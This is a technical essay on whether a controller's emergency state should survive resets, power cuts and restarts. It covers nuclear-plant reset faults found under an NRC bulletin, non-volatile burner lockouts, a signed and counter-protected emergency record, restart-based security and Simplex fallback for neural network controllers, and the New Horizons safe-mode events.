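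Hackett's *Technical Evaluation of the Electrical, Instrumentation, and Control Design Aspects* found that the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota met the criteria. The finding relied on the utility's own statement that it had reviewed the schematics and found no fault. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Prairie Island Nuclear Generating Plant* made acceptance conditional on successful tests, which seems wise given what happened at San Onofre.

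Commonwealth Edison proposed no new tests at its Quad Cities plant in Illinois. In its *Response to IE Bulletin 80-06* (1980), the company argued that routine surveillance already confirmed that the wiring matched the schematics. But it said that checking the effect of resets at its Dresden plant would require special in-depth tests during shutdowns.

### What the reviews found

The drawing review at Beaver Valley found equipment that moved on reset, contrary to the plant's safety analysis report. Dunn (1980), in *Beaver Valley Power Station, Unit No. 1*, lists four groups of valves and dampers that needed a seal-in. They included a containment isolation valve on the air ejector vent, which reopened on reset if a high-radiation alarm was also present. For two groups of dampers, the operator would have to release them at local controls outside the control room. That makes a casual release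 unlikely, but it could be a problem if radiation made the area hard to reach.

At Point Beach in Wisconsin, the review found three devices in each unit. *Point Beach 1 and 2* (Novak, 1981) reports that the utility agreed to modify one of them, a solenoid valve in the control room ventilation, so that the room's air would keep recirculating after a reset of containment isolation. The other two were valves that feed an additive into the containment spray, and the utility asked to leave them unmodified.

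The Omaha Public Power District told the NRC in February 1981 that it had evaluated 43 components at its Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska and planned to change the circuits of five. One was a valve that would open on reset and release gas from storage tanks through the stack. A radiation monitor would have closed the valve again if the gas was too radioactive, but the utility chose to keep it closed on reset. The other four components supply cooling water to the heat exchangers used in a shutdown. The utility might also make changes to protect two pumps, and it planned no circuit changes for the remaining 36 components.

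Some faults appeared at more than one plant. Lainas (1981) reports in *Millstone 1* that the plant modified four valves on its isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by condensing its steam. Commonwealth Edison found three valves at Dresden that would reopen on a manual reset of that plant's isolation condenser, and agreed to modify them.

The owner of WNP-2, a plant in Washington State, carried out its tests before startup, as a condition of the plant's license. The tests revealed some valves that reopened on reset, and the owner modified them. Houston (1983) reports in *WNP-2* that a further review then found the same fault in four containment isolation valves in the system that fills the containment with nitrogen. The owner agreed to keep these four closed, with their power disconnected, until it had changed their circuits. Disconnecting the power prevented a reset from reopening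 the valves, but it also prevented operators from opening them. This was acceptable because the plant would not need the nitrogen system until about six to eight months after the reactor's first chain reaction.

The replies can't be added up into a national total because utilities counted different things. Fort Calhoun counted components, while Quad Cities listed 11 manual resets that each affect a whole system. A preliminary evaluation in the NRC library also lists 11 systems that might change position on a manual reset. It probably refers to Quad Cities, though its library entry doesn't name the utility. The place to look for a count across all plants is the NRC's closeout report on Bulletin 80-06, which is listed as a related report in the catalog entry for the NRC's *Closeout of IE Bulletin 80-15*.

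### Equipment that utilities left to move

The regulator allowed exceptions from the start. In *Selected Issues Program*, which describes the method for reviewing overrides and resets, Kountanis (1980) says that automatic valve movement on reset may be acceptable where containment isolation is not involved. Reviewers were to decide case by case, considering the system's purpose, its designers' intent and whether the operating procedures were suitable.

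The reasons that utilities gave for leaving circuits alone varied a good deal:

| Plant | Equipment that may move on reset | Reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Point Beach | Spray-additive valves | Operators would reset the spray only to stop it, and can always control the valves by hand |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Main feedwater control valves | Other valves upstream stay shut and the main pumps stay off |
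| Watts Bar | Fans inside the containment | Restarting them helps to mix the air |
| Fort Calhoun | Valves for cooling water to the bearings of emergency pumps | Alarms would show the loss of flow and operators could correct it |
| Dresden | Auxiliary oil pump for a turbine-driven emergency pump | Stopping it saves its direct-current supply, and a pump on the turbine shaft takes over |
| Zion | Dampers on the containment fan coolers | Procedures tell operators to set the switches to match the dampers' emergency position |

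Beaver Valley's reason is among the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. The control valves can open, but feedwater can't get through while the upstream valves are shut, and a reset doesn't reopen the upstream valves. Watts Bar made much the same argument for its own feedwater control valves.

At Point Beach, the NRC accepted a reason that depends on what an operator intends by pressing reset. This looks like the assumption that caused the trouble at North Anna, but it is easier to defend here because the signal controls the spray, and the additive is useless unless the spray is running.

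Fort Calhoun's reason for letting its 16 valves close on reset is weaker. The valves supply water to the bearing coolers of the containment spray and safety injection pumps, and they close even if the pumps are running. The utility relied on operators to see the alarms and reopen the valves during an accident, when they might be dealing with many other alarms. With a seal-in, operators would not have needed to reopen the valves.

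The Zion argument also depends on operators setting the switches correctly before the reset. The NRC accepted a justification for leaving containment fan cooler dampers unmodified, in an evaluation that was probably about Zion.

Commonwealth Edison also argued more generally that equipment need not stay in its emergency mode once the signal had cleared and the need for it had passed, and that the bulletin did not require this. The company said the equipment only had to be able to start again if the signal came back. By that test, a circuit is faulty if a reset blocks the next signal, but not just because the reset returns the equipment to normal.

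This test would catch some serious faults, but a spray pump that cycled on and off with the pressure would pass it. At Quad Cities, the company described the system-level resets as the deliberate operator action that returns equipment to normal. Hackett considered it a violation of section 4.16 of IEEE 279 for equipment to return to its non-safety mode on reset. The disagreement was partly about which button press counted as a reset and which as a release.

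In *Quad Cities Station Nuclear Power Station, Units 1 and 2*, Novak (1982) counts ten cases in which a system-level reset might return equipment to normal. The company agreed to modify one, which involved three groups of containment isolation valves, and the NRC accepted its justifications for the other nine.

Utilities disagreed about whether a reset should close automatic depressurization valves. At Dresden, pressing the timer reset button closes all five valves, and Commonwealth Edison considered this proper operation. At Duane Arnold, the plan was to fit a seal-in to each of the four valves, so that each would stay open after a reset until an operator turned its own switch to "close/reset".

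## The case for an emergency state that survives loss of power and restart

The seal-in planned for Duane Arnold's depressurization valves would keep them open through a reset but not through a power cut, because the relay needs current to stay in position. If only a person should end an emergency state, this is a gap, because a power cut would end it before anyone had checked the plant or decided to do so. A software controller that returns to its initial state when it restarts has more such gaps, since any crash, dip in the supply or watchdog action would also end the emergency state without authorization.

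This view doesn't require a controller to keep working without power, only to come back in its emergency state.

A rough calculation gives the size of the problem. Suppose restarts happen at random, λ times a day on average, and people take T days to deal with an emergency and release the equipment. The chance of at least one restart in that time is:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

If a controller restarts once every 30 days and an emergency lasts a day, the chance of a restart during the emergency is about 3 percent. The real figure is probably higher, because restarts and emergencies often have the same cause. A voltage dip can trip a machine and crash its controller, and a burst of alarms can stall a program until the watchdog restarts it. People also tend to restart equipment that has stopped working, and they can mistake a machine in its emergency state for one that has failed.

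### Volatile and non-volatile lockout

Some equipment is meant to leave its emergency state when power returns. The European standard EN 298, which covers automatic controls for gas and oil burners, provides for both this practice and the stricter one of keeping the emergency state through a loss of power. A burner control closes the fuel valves when a protective device responds or when it detects an internal fault. It may then lock out, meaning it won't try to relight the burner on its own.

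CEN's *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2022) defines two kinds of lockout. A non-volatile lockout allows a restart only after a manual reset of the control. A volatile lockout also allows a restart after the main power is interrupted and restored.

The case for volatile lockout is that people usually switch something off and on deliberately. A householder whose boiler has gone cold knows that it has stopped, and is probably close enough to smell gas. The manufacturer also doesn't need to include memory that survives a power cut. When power returns, the control goes through its start-up sequence and closes the gas valve again if it detects no flame within a set safety time. A single mistaken restart therefore releases a limited amount of unburnt fuel.

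But the definition covers any interruption of power, whatever the cause. A storm that cuts the power for two seconds releases the lockout just as the householder would. Repeated cuts would release it each time, which could defeat a limit on automatic retries. In a large building, the person who restores power may be at a switchboard in the basement and not know that a burner on the roof had locked out.

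Siemens sells a burner control, the LME7, whose lockout survives a power failure. *Basic Documentation LME7* (2018) gives these responses:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Mains failure without a lockout | Restart |
| Voltage falls below the minimum | Safety shutdown |
| Voltage rises above the minimum again | Restart |
| No flame at the end of the safety time | Lockout |
| Flame goes out during operation | Lockout or one repeat attempt, depending on the program module |
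| Mains failure during a lockout | Lockout continues |

To end the lockout, someone presses the reset button for about one second, but less than three. The reset works only if every contact in the supply line is closed and the voltage is high enough.

The first and last rows show that the LME7 restarts by itself after an ordinary power cut and needs a person only if it had already locked out. This answers the objection that non-volatile lockout would leave a building without heat after every power cut until someone pressed a button.

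The person who resets a non-volatile lockout may not be at the burner. The previous edition of the standard, SIST's *Automatic burner control systems for burners and appliances* (2012), added requirements for resetting a lockout remotely. Someone who resets a burner from another building still makes a decision to reset it, but can't smell whether gas is leaking near the burner.

### What a software controller loses

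A restart erases a controller's working memory, including any emergency state stored in an ordinary variable. The controller usually also loses its place in any sequence, its running timers and its pending commands. The program, its settings and any retained variables survive. The position of a motor-operated valve or a latched stop button may also preserve some evidence of what happened before the restart.

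A controller can therefore restart with the pressure limit at which it should act still stored, but no record that it has acted. If it was counting down to a delayed pump start, as at North Anna, the countdown is also lost, and nothing will begin it again if the actuation signal has cleared.

A program that responds to a change in a signal can also miss a stop input that comes on just before a crash. After restarting, it may read the input as on from its first cycle, detect no change and do nothing. A program that responds to the input's present value avoids this fault, but it still misses the emergency if the input has gone off by then.

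Constellation, a software framework for controlling laboratory instruments, has strict rules for leaving an emergency state and a separate rule for starting up. Each instrument has its own program, called a satellite. *Constellation* (Spannagel, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes two states for abnormal situations. A satellite enters ERROR when something unexpected happens in its own code, its instrument or its data transfer. When it detects trouble in another satellite, it performs a controlled shutdown, which might include switching off a power supply's output, and then enters SAFE. Operators know what condition the equipment is in when a satellite is in SAFE, but not when it is in ERROR.

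A satellite can leave either state only by manual intervention through a controller, the program operators use to send commands in this framework. The satellite then returns to INIT, where it has its configuration but isn't yet ready to take data. One of the two controllers accepts Python scripts, so an experimenter could presumably automate the command and have it sent with nobody present. The framework is also designed on the assumption that every machine on its network is trustworthy. The rule that a person must intervene is therefore more of a convention than something the software can check.

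A newly started satellite begins in a state called NEW, with no configuration, so a satellite that crashed in SAFE would come back in NEW. It wouldn't resume work by itself, because it needs separate commands to initialize, launch and start. But the operator would see NEW on the screen instead of SAFE, and so would have no particular reason to ask what went wrong.

Other satellites may preserve some evidence of a crash that restarting the failed program can't erase. Satellites exchange heartbeats, which are regular messages reporting their state. If three heartbeats in a row fail to arrive from one satellite, the others treat it as unresponsive, interrupt their own operation and enter SAFE, unless the silent satellite's configuration marks it as dispensable. They stay in SAFE after the crashed program restarts.

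### A worked example

The simplest way to make an emergency state survive a restart is to have the controller always start in that state and stay there until somebody releases it. This requires no memory of the emergency. ABB's default start-up setting works this way. But someone then has to attend to every restart, even after a brief power cut to a machine that was running normally.

A stored record removes that drawback by showing when the controller can safely start by itself. The record's main benefit is therefore convenience, and the controller should leave the emergency state only if the record provides good evidence that it is safe to do so.

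The worked example below applies this to a software controller for a fuel valve. The valve's emergency position is closed, and it closes when it loses power. The design is an illustration and doesn't come from a standard.

1. The output to the valve stays off until the program has started and checked the emergency record. The hardware has to ensure this, because for a short time after power returns no program is running. Pumps that must run in an emergency are harder to deal with, since starting them all whenever power returns can cause problems too.
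2. The controller keeps the emergency record in storage that survives a power cut. When a trip signal arrives, the controller closes the valve first, then writes the record. It reports that the emergency state is in force only after it has read the record back. The device that sent the signal keeps sending it until that report arrives.
3. A missing, damaged or contradictory record counts as "held", meaning that the emergency state is still in force. The controller stores two copies, each with a checksum (a number calculated from the contents, which will almost certainly not match if the contents change). If either copy fails its checksum or the copies disagree, the controller stays in its emergency state. A new controller has no record, so somebody has to release it at installation.
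4. A release needs an authorization that the controller cannot produce. An authorized person signs a message with a digital key kept somewhere else, and the message gives the number of the emergency that it ends. The controller checks the signature, confirms that the trip signal is off and stores the signed message as its new record.
5. The emergency numbers come from a hardware counter that can go up but never down. At each new trip, the controller closes the valve, advances the counter and then writes the record. A signed release is valid only for the emergency whose number it carries.

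In step 2, the controller closes the valve first so that slow storage can't delay the protective action, and reports last so that nobody relies on an emergency state that hasn't been stored yet.

The check at start-up can be written as one line. Let intact be 1 if both copies pass their checksums and agree, signed be 1 if the record contains a properly signed release, and match be 1 if the number in the record equals the counter:

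E(0) = trip(0) OR NOT (intact AND signed AND match)

The controller starts in its emergency state if the trip signal is on or any of the three checks fails. It then follows the ordinary latch formula. In the trace from the opening section, the stored record would keep E at 1 through the restart at step 4, and the operator's release would end the emergency state at step 6.

### Crashes, corruption and an old backup

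Suppose emergency 6 is over. The record contains the signed release for that emergency, and the counter stands at 6. A new trip signal then starts emergency 7. The table shows what the controller finds if it restarts, with a normal restart at the end for comparison.

| Case | Record | Counter | State after restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash before the write, counter not yet advanced | Release of 6 | 6 | Held only if the trip signal is still on |
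| Crash before the write, counter advanced | Release of 6 | 7 | Held |
| Crash after the write | Emergency 7 | 7 | Held |
| Corrupted record | Unreadable | 7 | Held |
| Restore from a backup made before the trip | Release of 6 | 7 | Held |
| Restart after a proper release | Release of 7 | 7 | Normal |

The first row shows the design's weak point. The controller has closed the valve but stored nothing, so after the crash it finds a valid release. It stays in its emergency state only because the device that sent the signal has received no report and is still sending. A simple pressure switch can't hold its signal until a report arrives, so if the pressure recovered during the restart, the emergency would be lost. A relay that seals in the switch's signal until the controller reports would solve this, using a circuit much like the ones the reactor utilities added in the 1980s.

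A crash just after the counter reaches 7 doesn't cause this problem, because the release of emergency 6 is no longer valid, even though the controller hasn't yet written anything in its place.

A corrupted record safely leaves the controller in its emergency state. But if the storage is wearing out, this may happen after every restart, and staff will get used to signing releases without looking at the burner. A controller should therefore show whether it is holding because of an emergency or a bad record, and a bad record should lead to a repair.

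A technician can restore an old backup without any ill intent, for example by replacing a failed memory card and loading last month's copy. The checksum and signature are valid because they come from a real release, so only the counter shows that the record is out of date. If the technician replaces the whole controller, the new counter could happen to be at 6, so the signed release should also name the device it is valid for.

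In *AMORT-V1*, Das, Agendia and colleagues (2026) tested a hardware counter on a related problem. Their industrial controllers regularly report on the software they are running, and each report has a number that must not be used twice. A controller that restarts from an old copy of its data might repeat numbers. The researchers ran the open-source controller software OpenPLC on five Raspberry Pi computers and made them resume from old data in 150 trials for each recovery method.

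Without a hardware counter, the controllers reused 19,200 numbers, an average of 128 per trial. With a counter in a security chip called a TPM, they detected the old data in all 150 trials and reused none. Neither method reused a number in a separate set of ordinary restarts, so a test that only switched the controllers off and on would have found no difference between the two methods.

Das and colleagues also crashed the controllers deliberately. The system stayed secure when a crash came just after the counter had advanced, which corresponds to the second row of the table. Their numbers label reports rather than emergency states, so the experiment supports the use of the counter but not the rest of the worked example.

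The delays measured in the study are a good reason to close the valve before dealing with the record. Writing a small block of data so that it would survive a power cut typically took 4.24 milliseconds, and 7.37 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Reserving a new block of numbers with the security chip took 15.77 milliseconds, longer than the study's 10-millisecond control cycle.

Memory wear is much less of a problem for an emergency record than for numbered reports. If the chip's memory lasts for 500,000 writes, a controller that sends one report a second for ten years has to reserve at least 631 report numbers with each write. The worked example advances the emergency counter only at a new trip, so even with ten trips a day, the memory would last about 137 years.

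### A digital reactor protection system

The protection system in NuScale's US460, a small modular reactor design, follows some of the same principles in hardware. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* describes the underlying platform as logic circuits that operate without software or microprocessors, so the system has no program that can crash in the usual sense. Many of these circuits are in field-programmable gate arrays, chips that engineers configure for a particular task.

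When it receives power, a safety function module, which compares sensor readings with their limits, loads those limits from non-volatile memory. It doesn't use that memory again while in service, and staff must first take the module out of service to change a limit. The limits therefore survive a power cut, and a later fault in that memory doesn't immediately affect a running module. But keeping the limits doesn't by itself preserve the fact that an emergency was in progress.

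Most of the equipment moves to its emergency position when it loses power. To actuate an engineered safety feature, the system opens switches in an output module, which cuts power to the component's solenoids, and the component moves to its unpowered position. A complete loss of power has the same effect. General Design Criterion 23 of the US regulations is meant to achieve this. The NRC's draft staff evaluation, *Instrumentation and Controls*, summarizes the criterion as requiring a protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it is disconnected or loses energy.

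NuScale's design also treats missing information as a reason to act. If a voting module or an output module detects a failure on a bus that carries safety data, it signals a trip or actuation on that bus. This is the same choice as counting an unreadable record as "held". The output modules for the reactor trip breakers act only when two of three incoming signals agree, and this redundancy keeps a single failed connection from shutting down the reactor. The single controller in the worked example has no redundant signals to compare, so it will sometimes hold needlessly.

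The plant's ordinary control system can operate the safety equipment only when an "enable" input from a control room switch is active and no automatic or manual actuation signal is present. The second condition works like the set-dominant latch.

Failing safe determines where a valve goes when power is lost. Whether it stays there when power returns depends on how the output module starts up and whether the actuation signal is still present. If the signal had cleared and the enable input was still active from earlier, the ordinary control system could move the valve unless a seal-in survived the power cut or the outputs stayed off at start-up. An old switch position caused this sort of trouble in the Duane Arnold bypass valves. A useful test would therefore cut the power after the signal has cleared, with the enable input active, and check that nothing moves when power returns.

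If a restart ends an emergency state too early, operators can still use the manual actuation switches, which are hard-wired and work whatever the condition of the digital system. Someone who notices a valve moving can use them to move it back. But this depends on someone noticing, and a persistent emergency state is meant to avoid relying on that.

### Saved faults and intrusions

The main objection to saving any data across a restart is that restarts are useful because they erase data. A program in a bad state often works again after a restart. If the controller reloads its old data, it may reload the fault, or an intruder's changes, along with the emergency record.

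In *Trust Without Boundaries*, Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues (2026) found this problem in spacecraft flight software. They tested NASA's core Flight System, which more than 40 NASA missions have used, in a NASA simulator. The software lets applications save data across a reset and reloads the data without independently verifying them. In one experiment, a compromised application resumed its altered behavior after the processor reset, with no further command from outside. A reset is often the operators' last means of recovering a spacecraft, but here it could not guarantee a return to a known-good state.

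A comparison of the NASA software with four other open-source frameworks found incomplete recovery in all five. KubOS does somewhat better because it can restore an earlier copy of its operating system, but doing so leaves users' files in place.

This strong argument against saving everything is much weaker against saving a single record. The record in the worked example is a few numbers and perhaps a signature. The controller never runs it as code or takes settings from it. An engineer who suspects an intrusion can erase the program and install a clean copy, and the record will still keep the valve closed. If the engineer also erases the record, the controller starts in its emergency state.

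An intruder who can write to the storage can easily forge a "held" record, which would keep the burner off. That is a nuisance for a boiler, but it could be dangerous for equipment that people need to keep running. Forging a release is much harder, because a release must be signed with a key that isn't on the controller.

An intruder who controls the program doesn't need to forge the record, because they can make the program ignore it and open the valve. To prevent this, the check has to be in a separate device that the program can't alter, such as a safety relay between the controller and the valve. The same applies to an AI agent that can change the files on the machine where it runs.

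A persistent emergency state also changes the consequences of ordinary faults. A broken sensor that trips the controller after every restart will keep the burner off until someone replaces the sensor, which is probably right. A defect in the code that checks release signatures is worse, because the controller might reject every valid signature and never leave its emergency state.

Maintenance staff therefore need a way to bypass the check, and anyone who knows about the bypass can use it to release the controller from the emergency state. Schneider Electric's "reset to origin", which clears even the most durable variables, would have this effect in any controller that treats a missing record as normal, though it would leave the valve closed in the worked example. A bypass that required someone to visit the controller and replace a sealed part would be slow, but nobody could use it by accident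 or from another building.

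## The case for automatic recovery

Engineers who favor automatic recovery point to systems where nobody can reach a latch in time to release it, such as a spacecraft near Pluto or a machine that will crash within two seconds unless something steers it. Requiring someone to visit the controller and replace a sealed part can work for a boiler in a basement, but not for these systems.

Supporters of automatic recovery also point out that many faults are transient. A program freezes, a task takes too long, or a cosmic ray corrupts a value in memory, and a restart clears the fault. If the controller then stays in its emergency state until a person clears it, the system is out of use because of a problem that no longer exists. For some equipment, such as pacemakers and cars stalled in traffic, the wait can be dangerous.

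The more careful designs for automatic recovery replace release by a person with a test that the system carries out itself, rather than returning to normal just because a signal has cleared.

### Restarting in mid-air

A helicopter keeps moving while its computer restarts. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* describes a controller that chooses each command as if the computer might crash immediately afterwards. The motors follow the last command they received until the computer is running again, so that command has to be safe throughout the restart.

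Let c be the length of a control cycle, after which the controller normally sends a new command, and let r be the time a restart takes. Let S be the set of safe states, in which the helicopter isn't hitting anything or moving too fast. Inside S is a smaller set, I, of states from which a simple *base controller* can always find an acceptable command. A command is acceptable if it meets three conditions:

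1. The helicopter will be in I after time c, so the base controller can find another acceptable command if nothing goes wrong.
2. The helicopter will also be in I after time c + r if the motors keep following the same command, so the base controller can find another one after a crash and restart.
3. The helicopter will stay in S the whole time.

The base controller only keeps the helicopter safe. A more complex *mission controller*, which may be a neural network, flies it where it needs to go. In each cycle, a decision module checks the mission controller's command against the three conditions. If the command fails any of them, the module uses the base controller's command instead.

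A watchdog covers failures of the software itself. At the end of each cycle, a short program checks whether the decision module's output carries the number of the current cycle. If it does, the program sends the command and resets the watchdog. An old number means something has delayed or stopped the software, so the program lets the watchdog run out. The computer then restarts with a fresh copy of all its software from read-only storage.

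The base controller always has control in the first cycle after a restart, because the restart erases the previous command, which the decision module needs to predict where the helicopter is going. The mission controller can take over again in the next cycle without anyone's approval.

The researchers tried this on a simulated pendulum that the controller had to balance upright, and on a laboratory helicopter with two motors. The control cycle took 50 milliseconds and a restart took at most 250, so every command had to be safe for 300 milliseconds. They introduced seven kinds of fault. The base controller handled three without a restart, including a mission controller that commanded maximum voltage in the wrong direction. The other four, such as a frozen operating system, caused the computer to restart. The systems stayed safe and kept working afterwards.

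The method depends on a fast restart. The computer board originally took seconds to start, and the researchers had to change its start-up software to cut this to under 250 milliseconds. A longer restart makes the set I smaller. For a fast machine with a computer that restarts slowly, I can be empty, so no base controller could keep the machine safe through a restart.

The proof also assumes that no new system-level fault occurs in the first 250 milliseconds after a restart, because the base controller has to send at least one new command before the computer can safely restart again. A fault that comes back at every start would break this assumption, so the method is good evidence for automatic recovery from transient faults but gives no guarantee against lasting ones.

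### How long a machine can wait

Restarts can also remove an intruder's software. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a controller that restarts on a timer even when nothing seems wrong, because an intruder who controls the software could suppress any alarm. A small separate chip runs the timer and accepts only one new setting after each restart.

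After a restart, the network and debugging connections stay off for a while. During this isolated period, a simple safety controller steadies the machine, and another program calculates how long the computer can run before the next restart. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which an intruder takes over as soon as the connections come back on. Let d be the time until the next restart begins and r the time the restart takes. A value of d is safe if:

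1. No commands the intruder could send would bring the machine to an unsafe state within time d + r.
2. From any state the machine could be in at time d + r, the safety controller can keep it safe for a further recovery period.
3. By the end of that period, the machine will be in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

If the program can't find a safe value, the connections stay off and the safety controller keeps moving the machine away from danger. The return to normal operation therefore depends on how much margin the machine has.

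Abdi and colleagues calculated safe times for a laboratory helicopter and a simulated warehouse:

| | Helicopter | Warehouse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outcome | Rotors hit the surface below | Room goes below 20°C or above 30°C |
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Time to restart | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Average share of time the main controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

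The warehouse controller can restart automatically with almost no loss of running time, but the warehouse's temperature changes slowly enough that a person might get there in time. The helicopter needs automatic recovery much more, but loses more running time to it. Even with the longest safe time, its main controller could run for only 1.23 of every 1.62 seconds, or 76 percent, and the isolated period reduces this further.

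In the most severe test on the real helicopter, an attack switched off the rotors as soon as each isolated period ended. The helicopter never hit the surface, but it made no progress along its path because the computer spent nearly all its time restarting or running the safety controller. As Abdi and colleagues acknowledge, a restart doesn't fix the weakness that let the intruder in, so the same attack may work again. They vary the order in which tasks run to make a repeat attack harder.

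They also examined a simpler scheme that restarts at fixed intervals without calculating what is safe. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds within one interval. After k intervals, the chance that at least one attack has succeeded is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 2 percent, P reaches about 87 percent after 100 intervals. Restarts help against an attack that needs a long time to work, because each restart sends the intruder back to the beginning. They can be harmful if an attack is most likely to succeed soon after a start. In one example, an attack was most likely to succeed about 30 or 350 seconds after starting. Restarting every 20 seconds raised the chance that damage had occurred by any given time between 100 and 380 seconds. Restarts would probably also be harmful if an ordinary software fault tended to appear during start-up.

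### When a neural network gets control back

These restart designs build on the *Simplex architecture*, in which a simple controller that engineers can verify is ready to take over from a complex one they can't. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes commands but has only conditional authority to carry them out. If it loses that authority, the designer has to decide what test will restore it.

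Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a test for a neural network balancing a pendulum. Their safety monitor calculates an instability index from the pendulum's two angles and the speeds at which they are changing:

V = xᵀPx

Here x is the list of four measurements, and P is a table of weights that the researchers chose so that the backup controller can recover from any state where V is below 1. V is 0 when the pendulum is upright and still. The backup takes over when V reaches 1, and the network regains control only when V falls below 0.1.

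The gap between the thresholds keeps the controllers from switching back and forth. With a single threshold at 1, the network would regain control at 0.99, and its next mistake could push the index over the limit again. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that safety filters, which use online optimization to keep a controller's commands safe, also introduce this kind of chattering.

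If E is 1 when the backup has control, the switching rule is:

E(t+1) = (V(t) ≥ 1) OR (E(t) AND V(t) ≥ 0.1)

This is the latch formula from the opening section with V < 0.1 as the release condition, so a measurement rather than a person releases the latch.

The index measures only the pendulum's state, so a low value shows that the pendulum could survive another mistake, but not that the network has stopped making them. In one run, a strong push disturbed the pendulum and the network made the disturbance worse. The backup steadied the pendulum and the network resumed control, which was reasonable because the push was over. A network with a lasting fault would also pass this test each time the backup steadied the pendulum, and would then disturb it again.

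Each return of control also carries a small risk that a single bad command could move the pendulum from a state with V below 1 to one from which the backup can't recover. The monitor would have to check the predicted next state to rule this out, but Nesti and colleagues omitted this check because computing time was limited and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That may be fine for a few handovers, but the risk adds up if their number is unlimited.

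The same researchers chose a different rule for a wheeled rover. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the safe controller limits its speed to 1.5 meters per second and then to 1. These limits apply only while the obstacle is within a certain distance. If the obstacle gets closer still, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the neural network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the system triggered the stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

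They don't explain why only the rover needs a person, but the difference makes sense. Four measurements are enough to show whether the backup can balance the pendulum, but a distance reading can't show whether the obstacle in front of the rover is a box or a child, or whether it is about to move again.

Recent work on mobile robots mostly keeps the automatic return of control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module gives control back to the high-performance controller once the system is "safe and stable". Jäger and colleagues use several backup controllers and calculate the safe region for the current situation as the robot runs. This lets the robot choose the backup best suited to recovery and gives the unverified controller more room to operate. The robot stayed safe when they introduced faults, and the backups protected it from the errors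 of a controller trained to imitate examples. A larger safe region should mean fewer takeovers, and so fewer decisions about when to give control back.

Some designs don't allow recovery. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that can detour to a repair shop, pull over or make an emergency stop, depending on what has failed. It can move to a more restricted mode but never to a less restricted one. Fu and colleagues checked the design with a model of over a billion states, which is strong evidence that the car enters the right mode. But the model assumes that every fault is permanent, so it can't show whether returning to normal driving after a transient fault would be safe.

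### Waiting for Earth

On July 4, 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, NASA's New Horizons spacecraft overloaded its main computer by compressing data while writing the flyby commands to memory. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode, stopped its observations and radioed Earth (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*).

Exchanging a message and reply with the spacecraft took nine hours, and SpaceNews reported that recovery could take one to several days. The cause was a timing flaw in the command sequence, and NASA found no hardware or software fault. The mission had no similar operation planned for the rest of the encounter.

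This case supports automatic recovery only weakly because, although the spacecraft was healthy, the wait did little harm. The team lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from July 4 to the end of the close approach, and none of the 30 was necessary for the mission's main scientific goals. The team also chose part of the delay, to concentrate on preparing for the flyby instead of resuming observations as soon as possible.

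During the flyby, by contrast, the computer would be in encounter mode, in which it would reboot and rejoin its planned sequence in about seven minutes without waiting for Earth. The planners scheduled each of the most important observations more than once, seven minutes apart, so that a single reboot wouldn't lose the data. According to Lakdawalla, they also ruled out writing to that memory again during the encounter, since this was the known cause of the problem.

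Automatic recovery was the better choice for the flyby, because the spacecraft would have passed Pluto before anyone could diagnose a fault. If the fault had returned after every reboot, the mission might have lost its observations, but waiting in safe mode would have lost them too. The usual objection to retrying, that a lasting fault gets more chances to do harm, therefore mattered little here.

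After its Pluto flyby, New Horizons went back to waiting for people to respond to faults. An error in loading commands put it in safe mode for just over 24 hours while it was traveling to its next target. It suspended its planned activities and kept its antenna pointed at Earth, according to NASA's *New Horizons Exits Brief Safe Mode, Recovery Operations Continue*. The mission used both automatic recovery and waiting for people, and people decided in advance when each would apply.

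### A few tries, then a lockout

Burner controls often combine the two approaches by restarting a limited number of times and then waiting for a person. *User Manual LMS14* (2015), for a Siemens boiler control, summarizes the limits in EN 676, a European burner standard. If no flame appears at start-up, the control may restart up to three times, running the complete start program each time. If the last permitted attempt also fails, the control must go into non-volatile lockout, which a power cut can't clear. If the air supply fails during ignition or operation, the control may restart only once. Whoever sets up the control can also make it lock out immediately when no flame appears.

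The manual doesn't say why the limits differ. One possible reason is that a missing flame may only mean that a spark failed, while a fan that isn't delivering air is more likely to be broken.

Suppose a restart clears a transient fault with probability 0.9 and the tries are independent. The chance that all three fail is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Only 0.1 percent of transient faults end in a lockout. A lasting fault persists through all three retries, and each retry is another chance for it to do harm. In a burner, each retry might release some unburnt gas.

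Suppose 950 of every 1,000 faults are transient and 50 are lasting. The table shows what each try adds, including a fourth that the standard doesn't allow.

| Try | Transient faults cleared | Transient faults remaining | Extra exposures to lasting faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 855 | 95 | 50 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 8.55 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 50 |

Without retries, all 1,000 faults would need a visit, and a technician would usually find nothing wrong. With three tries, about 51 need a visit, and 50 of those are lasting. Staff are then less likely to start releasing lockouts without checking.

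Each further try saves a tenth as many visits as the one before but adds the same number of exposures. The third try saves 8.55 visits and adds 50 exposures, so it is worthwhile only if an exposure is less than about a sixth as bad as a visit. The fourth saves less than one visit. If an exposure could cause an explosion, even the first try might not be justified.

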